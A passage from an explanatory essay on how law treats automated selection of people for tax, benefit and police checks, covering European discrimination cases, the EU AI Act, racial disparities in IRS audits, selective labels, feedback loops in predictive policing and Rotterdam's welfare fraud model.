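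In principle, this leaves room for cases in which ethnicity contributes to a selection without being decisive. The Hague judges recognised such cases, but defined "decisive" so broadly that almost no case qualifies. They held that a characteristic is decisive if officers would not have selected the person without it, even if several other factors were decisive too. On this view, an authority cannot justify any ethnic criterion that changes a selection, and has no reason to use one that does not. The judges still considered the possibility that ethnicity was not decisive, and found that the state had not shown very weighty reasons for using it in that case either. They prohibited selection based even partly on race in these checks. The state decided not to appeal, according to Houthoff's *Royal Netherlands Military Constabulary finally banned from profiling based on ethnicity* (2023), a law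 firm notice that celebrates the result.

The strictness of the standard for indirect discrimination is more debatable. Amnesty International argues that courts almost automatically find discrimination when neutral criteria affect ethnic groups differently. The Romanian exam case does not fit this well, since the pupils belonged to an ethnic minority and lost because the burden on them was too small. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted France's ban on covering the face in public, although it recognised that the ban particularly affected Muslim women. An agency whose neutral model selects an ethnic minority more often should expect close scrutiny, but the difference in selection rates alone does not decide the case.

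### Criteria for screening air passengers

In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on automated selection in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19). The case concerned an EU directive under which police units screen airline booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The software checks passengers' data against databases and against criteria officials set in advance. The directive prohibits criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion and several other sensitive characteristics.

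The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but read strict limits into it. Even neutrally worded criteria must not place people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage, so removing the sensitive variables is not enough. Officials must also consider facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts that arouse suspicion. The judges were concerned about errors, because in 2018 and 2019 officials had, on later review, cleared at least five of every six people picked out by the automated screening. They therefore required an individual, non-automated review before any authority acts against a passenger.

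The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The directive refers to criteria determined in advance, which excludes criteria that a system keeps rewriting. The judges added that nobody may be able to explain why such a system picked someone out, which would make the result hard to challenge in court. The ruling does not prohibit every statistical model. A model that an agency trains once, examines and then keeps fixed does not change its own criteria, although the agency may still be unable to explain an individual score. The ruling interprets one directive on police data, so it applies to tax offices and benefit agencies only by analogy.

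### Who has to prove discrimination

A person selected for a check by a benefit agency usually does not know who else was selected. European law therefore divides the burden of proof. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers social protection, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The authority must then prove that it did not discriminate. The European Court of Human Rights follows a similar rule but has applied it unevenly in cases of racial profiling.

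The European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated the Convention because no independent body had investigated Basu's complaint. The police had conducted an inquiry, but the investigators belonged to the same hierarchy as the officer, and the administrative courts had not heard the witnesses. The court said that without a proper investigation it could not decide whether the check had been discriminatory. Judge Pavli, who partly dissented, objected that this rewards states for not investigating. He would have presumed discrimination and required Germany to show an objective reason for the check, since only the state could establish the facts.

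The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Affaire Wa Baile c. Suisse* (2024). Police stopped Mohamed Shee Wa Baile, a Swiss citizen, at Zürich station in 2015 on his way to work. He refused to identify himself, and they searched him until they found a document. The police said he had looked away when he saw them. A Swiss administrative court later found that the officers lacked sufficient reason for the check but did not decide whether it was discriminatory. The European Court presumed discrimination, and Switzerland failed to rebut the presumption.

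According to the court's press release, *Police failed to observe non-discrimination principle during identity check* (2024), reports of racial profiling by Swiss police supported the presumption of discrimination, and the judges criticised inadequate training and safeguards. The legal scholar Karin de Vries, in Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR Advances the Battle against Racial Profiling* (2024), thinks the Swiss finding that the check lacked a valid reason was decisive. She compares the case with *Muhammad v. Spain*, decided on the same day as *Basu*, in which the court dismissed statistics and reports about Spanish police as irrelevant.

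A French case from 2025 supports her caution. In *Seydi and Others v. France*, Khanna (2025) recounts how six men of North African or sub-Saharan origin complained about identity checks and only one of them won. Police had checked that man, Karim Touil, three times in ten days, once without any identifiable legal basis, and an officer had insulted and slapped him. These facts, together with statistics on profiling in France, were enough to shift the burden of proof. The other five lost because their checks had a legal basis and they could not show that the police had treated anyone else differently. The court held that statistics are not enough on their own. Khanna objects that the earlier ruling the court cited for this describes a move towards greater reliance on statistics. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Seydi and Others v France*, France's highest civil court had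 taken a similar position in 2016, accepting that the figures showed frequent checks on visible minorities but not that they were sufficient.

No European court has named a ratio of selection rates that always shifts the burden of proof. But statistics should carry more weight against a model than they did against the French police. National figures on identity checks combine the decisions of thousands of officers, so they are weak evidence of why one officer stopped a particular man. Figures on a model's selections describe the method that selected the claimant. They are also the usual evidence of indirect discrimination, for which the European Court of Human Rights has often accepted a presumption based on disproportionate effects. An agency can also list everyone its model has scored, whereas French police keep no written record of whom they check.

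### Secret criteria

The agency may refuse to hand over that list or the criteria behind it for fear of evasion. The same fear underlies the secrecy rule in Germany's Fiscal Code. It is a plausible reason to hide a threshold, but a less plausible reason to hide a criterion such as age or number of children.

Access rules differ between countries. In France, people affected by an algorithmic decision can normally ask for the rules behind it. But authorities can withhold documents if disclosure would hinder the detection of offences, and the French contributor to the collection on the invented fraud case expects this to limit access. Zußner thinks Austrian law gives no right to the source code where trade secrets or data protection prevent its disclosure. An association could still ask for the system's general logic and for the number of foreigners and citizens it has flagged. Those numbers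 may be more useful than the code for a claim of indirect discrimination.

An authority that keeps its selection method secret could also have to prove that the method does not discriminate. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 equal pay case, the EU Court of Justice ruled that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to an opaque risk score and a large difference in selection rates, although *Danfoss* did not concern government checks.

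In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several authorities to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, fearing that people would adjust their behaviour. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life because it was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

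The court also saw a danger of discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem neighbourhoods, and the system might have made unintended connections with low income or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, the judges could not tell whether the state had done enough about this danger. Discrimination therefore contributed to the ruling on privacy, but the court left it largely undecided as a separate claim.

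A possible compromise is to keep the criteria from the public but show them to a court. In the passenger case, the EU Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to sue, although the authority need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If they do sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the claimant, except where state security is at risk. An independent investigation could serve a similar purpose. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality*, guidance on AI in social services, applies the duty from *Basu* to these systems. A data team that is the only body to have tested its own agency's model for bias is in much the same position as the German police who investigated their colleague.

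### The federal retreat in the United States

As *Wayte* shows, a discrimination claim under the American constitution requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination on grounds of race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many state benefit programmes. For decades, regulations under Title VI also prohibited methods of administration that had unjustified discriminatory effects, even without a discriminatory purpose. American law calls such indirect discrimination disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government.

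In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin removing them. The Department of Justice repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its rules on discriminatory effects. Congress has not repealed the statutes, and intentional discrimination remains illegal. But if a state's fraud score selects someone because of a proxy variable, that person can no longer expect the federal government to take up a case based on effects alone.

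Individuals can still sue under some state laws, such as the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which prohibits state and local authorities from using criteria that have discriminatory effects on racial and certain other groups. Such laws do not bind the IRS. Title VI did not cover the IRS's own audits even before the repeal, because it applies to recipients of federal money and not to the federal government itself.

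### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before anyone complains about them. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention systems that help determine whether recipients are legitimately entitled to their benefits. A model that selects claimants for checks probably falls into this high-risk category, although the Act does not name such models. Rules written entirely by people, such as an instruction to check every late claim, fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

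Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law in the collection on the invented fraud case, takes the opposite view. He argues that a fraud model only prepares a human decision and that the Act exempts fraud detection. Neither argument is convincing. The exception for preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people, and a personal risk score does this. The exemption for detecting financial fraud appears in the entry on credit scoring, not in the one on public benefits.

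The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and examine their training data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination. Public authorities that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. People affected by a decision based on a system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Act sets no limit on differences in selection rates, so an authority can meet its duties under the Act and still lose a discrimination case.

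In law enforcement, the high-risk list includes profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Act also prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the recitals, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. A model that selects tax returns for an ordinary audit will therefore usually be exempt from the high-risk duties, although discrimination law still applies to the tax office. The high-risk duties will probably apply to a similar model for benefit claims. Models that select companies are mostly outside the list because the relevant entries concern natural persons.

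The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties for benefits and law enforcement were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under the original Act, high-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by 2 August 2030.

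## What the model is told to find

The target an agency chooses for a model can lead the agency to check one group far more often than another, even if it trains the model on accurate records, leaves out every protected ground and applies the same cut-off to everybody.

In an invented example, a tax office can audit one of two people who both claim a tax credit for low earners. One is a parent whose child may not have lived at the parent's address long enough to qualify. There is a 60% chance that the claim is wrong, in which case the office has overpaid $3,000. The other is a shop owner who may have left out cash sales. There is a 30% chance of this, in which case the office is owed $12,000, made up of $10,000 in unpaid tax and $2,000 in overpaid credit. Auditing the parent by letter costs $23 in staff time, while going through the shop's books costs $370.

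| Target | Parent | Shop owner | Whom the office audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error | 60% | 30% | Parent |
| Expected credit overpaid | $1,800 | $600 | Parent |
| Expected total missing, tax and credit | $1,800 | $3,600 | Shop owner |
| Expected total per dollar of staff time | $78 | $10 | Parent |

All four rows use the same facts, and none contains a mistake. If most people in the parent's position belong to one ethnic group and most of the shop owners to another, the office's choice of target determines which group gets more audits. Requiring equal criteria does not settle that choice, because the office would apply any of the four targets to everyone in the same way.

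### Race and tax audits in the United States

American tax audits show this effect on a large scale. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 enforcement audits the IRS carried out on them. It also used the results of nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS picked returns at random and checked them almost line by line.

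The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a probability of 70% as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer, which tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability and compares its values at 0% and 100%, which tends to overstate the gap. Voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits.

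The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, and by the higher, 1.71% and 0.36%. Estimates for four other years between 2010 and 2018 show comparable gaps.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and moderate earnings and can result in a payment from the government. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of everyone else. Black taxpayers claimed the credit more often, but in the researchers' main calculation this explained only about a fifth of the gap, while differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants explained 70% to 73%. The second share ranged from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing up the gap. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the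 rate of other claimants. The difference was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependants, at more than four percentage points.

Among claimants with similar amounts of missing tax, the researchers found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often at every level. Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in audit rates. Deliberate discrimination is also an unlikely explanation, because software selected most of these returns without any information on race.

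### Overclaimed credits or all missing tax

According to public documents, the IRS's main programme for selecting EITC returns looks for people who claimed credits they were not entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues simulated a broader target, the total amount of tax missing for any reason. They treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population, ranked them by each target and selected the top 1.45%, the share the IRS had audited. They did this both with the actual amounts, which no agency can know in advance, and with the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The table gives the lower estimates of the racial gap.

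| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total missing tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total missing tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicts credit overclaims produces audit rates close to the IRS's real ones, which suggests that the target is an important cause of the gap. This evidence is indirect because the IRS keeps its actual selection method confidential. When the target is total missing tax, the gap reverses, and other claimants are audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants.

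The IRS would not have noticed any of this from the hit rate. Of the returns that the credit model selects, 89% have some tax missing, compared with 90% for the model that predicts total missing tax. The average amount missing differs much more, at $5,952 for the credit model and $10,164 for the other.

The two targets select different people because they pick up different mistakes. Among the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% included a child or other dependant whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and 27% understated business income. Among the returns with the most missing tax, 27% had an error about a dependant and 86% understated business income. A credit has a maximum ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014), but there is no limit to how much income someone can leave out. Some of the people with the most missing tax hid so much income that they appeared poor enough to qualify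 for the credit.

These mistakes vary by race. By the lower estimate of the difference, auditors rejected at least one dependant on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Other claimants were about two and a half times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 5% with the most unreported business income. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point to the rules on family relationships as a likely factor. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps support the partner's child generally cannot claim that child, while a married step-parent can.

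The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting by actual credit overclaims produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points between Black and other claimants, while the IRS's real selection produced one of 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for part of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, but the father was missing from the records of 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 37% for other taxpayers. When the researchers removed six variables strongly associated with race from their simulated credit model, the racial gap shrank substantially and the model performed about as well.

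Policymakers may have good reason to pursue overclaimed credits first if they regard a wrongful payment from public funds as worse than an unpaid tax bill of the same size. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claims to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. But they note that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other missing tax, so the agency can reconsider this priority without new legislation.

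The necessity test in European discrimination law could apply to a model's target as well as to its variables. An agency that selects a minority more often might then have to explain why a target with less effect on that minority would not serve its aim. The credit target is hard to defend if the aim is to recover missing tax, but easier to defend if the aim is to prevent wrongful credit payments. A court would therefore need to look closely at how the agency defines its aim.

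### Audits of high and low earners

The choice of target also affects how audits are divided between rich and poor. Economists use the term vertical equity for the appropriate treatment of people whose circumstances differ, such as taxpayers with different incomes. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the same random audits in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* and found that the share of returns understating tax by more than $200 rises with income, and that the average understatement is largest in the top tenth of incomes. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than almost every other group with incomes up to $1 million.

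A more accurate model can make this mismatch worse. The researchers simulated about 1.1 million audits a year, using models that predict whether a return understates tax by more than $200. Audits chosen by a simple statistical method, similar to the one the IRS has traditionally used, found $6.1 billion, and 12.8% of them were of people without such an error. A random forest reduced that share to 3.5%, but its audits found only $3.1 billion and included nobody from the top fifth of earners. A model with a yes-or-no target ranks the most certain cases first, regardless of the size of the error, and errors are easier to predict among lower earners, although high earners make more of them.

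When Black and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the amount instead, audits moved sharply towards high earners and found $10.2 billion. But 23.3% of the audits now fell on people without a significant error, and the number of such audits rose from about 39,000 to about 262,000 a year. High earners can usually afford an accountant more easily, but their audits tend to be more demanding. Elzayn and colleagues cite estimates that an audit by letter costs the taxpayer $643 in time and expenses, compared with $4,431 for one in which an examiner visits.

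Keeping the yes-or-no target but forcing the model to treat income groups more equally worked less well than predicting amounts. When Black and colleagues required a random forest to detect errors at the same rate in every income group, the tax it found fell to $0.7 billion. Requiring instead that the audit rate never fall as income rose reduced the total by only about $50 million, to $3 billion. That was still less than a third of what the model found by predicting amounts.

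The racial gap in audits depends most on which kinds of error the model's target includes. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, predicting amounts lowered Black claimants' audit rate relative to that of other claimants when the model looked for all missing tax, but raised it when the model looked for overclaimed credits.

### The cost of auditor time

These comparisons hold the number of audits fixed whatever the target, but auditing a business takes far more staff time than mailing a request for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. Elzayn and colleagues calculated the cost of each IRS audit by multiplying the hours logged by staff pay. An EITC audit cost $369.70 on average if the return reported substantial business income and $23.09 if it did not. The invented example at the start of this section uses rounded versions of these figures.

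Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all missing tax would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Annual examination costs would rise from $13 million to $134 million, while the missing tax found would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. Each additional dollar of staff time would find about $15, or about $6 with the higher cost figures from the IRS's very thorough research audits. These estimates leave out appeals and debts that the IRS never collects, but the margin is wide enough to make the change look worthwhile.

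However, an agency with a fixed budget has no extra money for more expensive audits. Black and colleagues estimated that audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. They gave each model a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on audits in an average year, and selected the returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar spent. Almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes, even when the model predicted amounts. If the IRS ranks cases by return on spending, it can therefore still end up auditing the poor, even after choosing a target that leads to high earners.

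Low-income audits are cheap partly because the IRS does most of them by post and treats a missing reply as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of EITC audits by letter went against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, nobody answered or the answer was insufficient. Some of these people may have been entitled to the credit, but their lost payments still count as money recovered, which makes such audits look more productive than they are.

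Budget cuts have added to the imbalance. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by post but 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

### What the IRS changed after 2023

Elzayn and colleagues released a first version of their study in January 2023. In May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers disproportionately. He said the IRS was considering a broader target than EITC overclaims. In September, the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and several other credits in fiscal 2024. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and planned to test two alternative ways of selecting EITC returns. In his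 *Prepared Remarks* to a Treasury advisory committee (Werfel 2023), the commissioner promised to publish the results but did not say whether either test used the broader target.

Doing fewer EITC audits narrows the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, because most of the gap comes from them. But it does not change the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other EITC claimants. If the IRS had done half as many EITC audits for 2014 with the same selection method, it would have audited about 1.5% of Black claimants and 0.5% of others, still a ratio of almost three to one.

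The IRS has changed its selection method too. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes a new EITC risk-scoring system and efforts to fill in missing data about parents. The IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a pool of returns that changes during the filing season. The subcommittee could not tell from the available data whether these measures would reduce the disparity, nor could it verify the IRS's claim that dishonest tax preparers were partly responsible for the higher audit rate.

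Outside reviewers found weaknesses in how the IRS monitors its selection methods. GAO urged the IRS to consider more performance measures for automatically selecting credit audits. According to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, GAO found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, the programme that selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* confirmed in August 2025 that the IRS had cut these audits significantly and moved staff to other work. But the IRS had no results yet, and TIGTA criticised it for not setting measurable goals to reduce the racial disparity.

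Since then, staff cuts have left the IRS with fewer resources for the expensive audits that a broader target requires. Its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Meanwhile, the apparent case for pursuing credits has grown stronger, as the estimated share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The Treasury's advisers had blamed earlier reports like this for pressure from Congress, GAO and TIGTA to audit more EITC claimants. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) described audits as still concentrated at the two ends of the income scale, with middle earners least likely to be audited.

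## Learning from past checks

Even with a well-chosen target, a model can learn the wrong things, because an agency knows the outcome only for the cases it has checked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a past case, such as "error" or "no error", and labels are selective when earlier decisions determined which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released. Similarly, the data used to train a model for selecting checks reflect both people's errors and officials' choices about which cases to check.

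Two invented districts, East and West, each have 10,000 benefit households, and 10% of the households in each have an error in their claim. The agency randomly selects 600 households in East and 400 in West to check, and finds 60 errors in East and 40 in West. East now has 60% of the known errors but only half of the actual ones.

The effect on a model depends on how the agency treats unchecked households. If the agency records them as having no error, the error rate in the training data is 0.6% in East and 0.4% in West, so the model gives East a higher score. If the agency trains the model only on checked households, the rate is 10% in both districts and the distortion disappears.

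But leaving out unchecked households works only if officials picked cases the same way in both districts. Suppose half of the 600 checks in East followed tips, and 30% of those found an error. East's hit rate rises to 20%, and the model treats its households as twice as risky as West's, although the base rates are still equal.

Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the data include every fact that officials relied on. If officials have never checked a certain kind of household, the data contain no such cases to give more weight to.

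### Feedback loops

The distortion can last, or grow, if the agency uses the errors it has already found to decide where to check next. Suppose it can make 1,000 checks a year in East and West. It could divide them in proportion to the errors it has found in each district so far, or make them all in the district where it has found more. The table shows the expected results when both districts keep a base rate of 10%.

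| Year | Checks in proportion to past finds, East / West | Errors found so far | All checks to the leading district, East / West | Errors found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 |
| 2 | 600 / 400 | 120 / 80 | 1,000 / 0 | 160 / 40 |
| 3 | 600 / 400 | 180 / 120 | 1,000 / 0 | 260 / 40 |

Under the proportional rule, the original split persists because the agency counts the errors it found and ignores how many checks it took to find them. Under the other rule, the agency stops checking West in the second year, and by the end of the third year, 87% of all recorded errors are in East. Both outcomes can occur even if no official is prejudiced. If the agency divided the number of errors found by the number of checks, it would see a hit rate of 10% in both districts.

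Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how the proportional rule behaves in the long run. In their model, an urn holds red balls for one area's crime records and black balls for another's. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

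If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting records. This value is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters n_r and n_b, the numbers of red and black balls at the start. Its average is the starting share of red balls, n_r / (n_r + n_b). With 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, the final share of red lies between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases. With six and four, the range is roughly 30% to 86%. The crime rate does not appear in the formula, so the officer never learns that the two areas are alike.

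If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the area with the higher rate, although it has just 52% of the crime. This happens because the chance that the next new ball belongs to the lower-crime area is always slightly below that area's current share of the urn. With such similar rates, this can take very long. A rough calculation from the same model suggests that, starting from 50 balls of each colour, it would take more than a trillion finds for the lower-crime area's share to fall to 10%. The process is much faster when rates differ more and old records expire. In simulations with figures from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues found that nearly all visits went to one area within 1,000 days.

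Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where officers go, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose ignoring a share of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how heavily the police patrol the area. If 90% of visits go to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the model, this restores the true shares. However, it relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate in both areas, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

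### From Oakland to Baltimore

The urn model built on an earlier simulation. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as those elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts where crime will occur. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

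To study feedback, the researchers assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between its forecasts for targeted places and for the rest of the city kept widening. This feedback loop therefore depends on an assumption about how police behave, although the bias the algorithm inherited comes from real records.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug crime is useful because surveys provide a comparison that does not depend on the police. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home.

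Later research both supports and limits the argument. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the effects of long-term use. The paper also describes a simulation based on Bogotá, which found that relying on victims' reports does not solve the problem, because the algorithm predicts fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true crime rate.

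Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore to compare predictive algorithms with traditional hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive methods were on average fairer and more accurate, but their bias grew faster, so they could do worse over a longer period. In some cases, policing drifted towards white neighbourhoods. Feedback loops amplify whatever imbalance the records contain, and officials can also create them by following past finds without a model.

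Police records are an extreme case because they contain the crimes officers found but not the searches that found nothing. A tax office or benefit agency normally records both, so it can calculate hit rates and avoid the counting mistake in the East and West example. Its records can still be misleading if officials chose cases differently in different groups or hardly checked some groups.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

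Rotterdam's training data raised both concerns. The city used its model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients each year and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally left the data in the source code of a file of charts, so the reporters could run the model on the records of real people.

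The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished. The city had chosen some of them at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed investigations, such as one of all men in one postcode. About half had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of a random sample. The city would not say how each person had been chosen. If tips were more often about women than men, the model could have learned to associate women with violations, just as tips made East look riskier than West.

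The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important variable. The reporters saw scores fall with age across the whole range, so the general pattern does not depend on those 52 people. However, the scores for the youngest recipients were based on very little evidence.

Rotterdam's audit office also criticised the training data, which covered only recipients the city had reinvestigated. The city had no outcomes for the others. The Dutch trade site Gemeente.nu suggests that the city should have used data on all recipients, but recording those it had not reinvestigated as law-abiding would have penalised the groups it checked most.

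The habits of earlier officials also affected the model's 315 variables. Dozens of them described appointments and other contact with the city, about 20 concerned language, and 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments of things like appearance. The model recorded any comment in certain fields as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Half the people had the code 0 for native language, and the city did not know what that code meant.

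To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the reporters made copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic, such as one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. They compared how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the top 10%. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed it. Changing all the language variables from good to poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it. Language can also stand in for ethnic origin, which is a separate problem. In the unaltered data, parents exceeded the cut-off about twice as often as people without children, but giving everyone one child had only a small effect. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that parents tend to share, such as past relationships.

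The reporters also constructed profiles, starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. People ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation. Making the person a woman moved the profile up 4,542 places, and two children added 2,134. A recent separation from a long-term partner added 3,267 and trouble paying bills added 1,959, which took the profile past the cut-off. A second profile, an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and whose caseworker doubted that he would find a job, rose by a similar amount. When the reporters combined features of both profiles, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the cut-off as a single Dutch man.

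These figures compare extremes, because the reporters built the profiles from characteristics they already knew would raise the score. The ranks are also approximate. The reporters did not have every recipient's score, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city had given them. The tests show how the model treated people, but not whether people with high scores broke the rules more often. The city refused to release the figures needed to find out.

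There is some evidence that the model did better than random selection, so the common claim that it did not is too strong. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own account, describes a pilot in which about 40% of investigations of high scorers led the city to end or reclaim a benefit, compared with 30% in a randomly chosen control group. The city ended the benefits of 22% of the 151 high scorers, compared with 9% of the control group. According to later internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. But the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at a graph of how well the model separated violators from others and called it "essentially random guessing".

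At the pilot's hit rates, 1,000 investigations based on the model would find something in about 100 more cases than 1,000 chosen at random, but 600 of the model-based investigations would still find nothing. The gain is modest, and it comes from a small pilot that the model's own developers reported. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the audit office Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, and that it had done too little to prevent biased results from this model.

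### Honest mistakes and fraud

Rotterdam called its project an analysis of benefit fraud, but trained the model to find any unlawful payment, whatever the recipient's intention. Someone who forgot to report a small change at home therefore received the same label as someone who hid a job. The city says many violations arise because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them do not understand.

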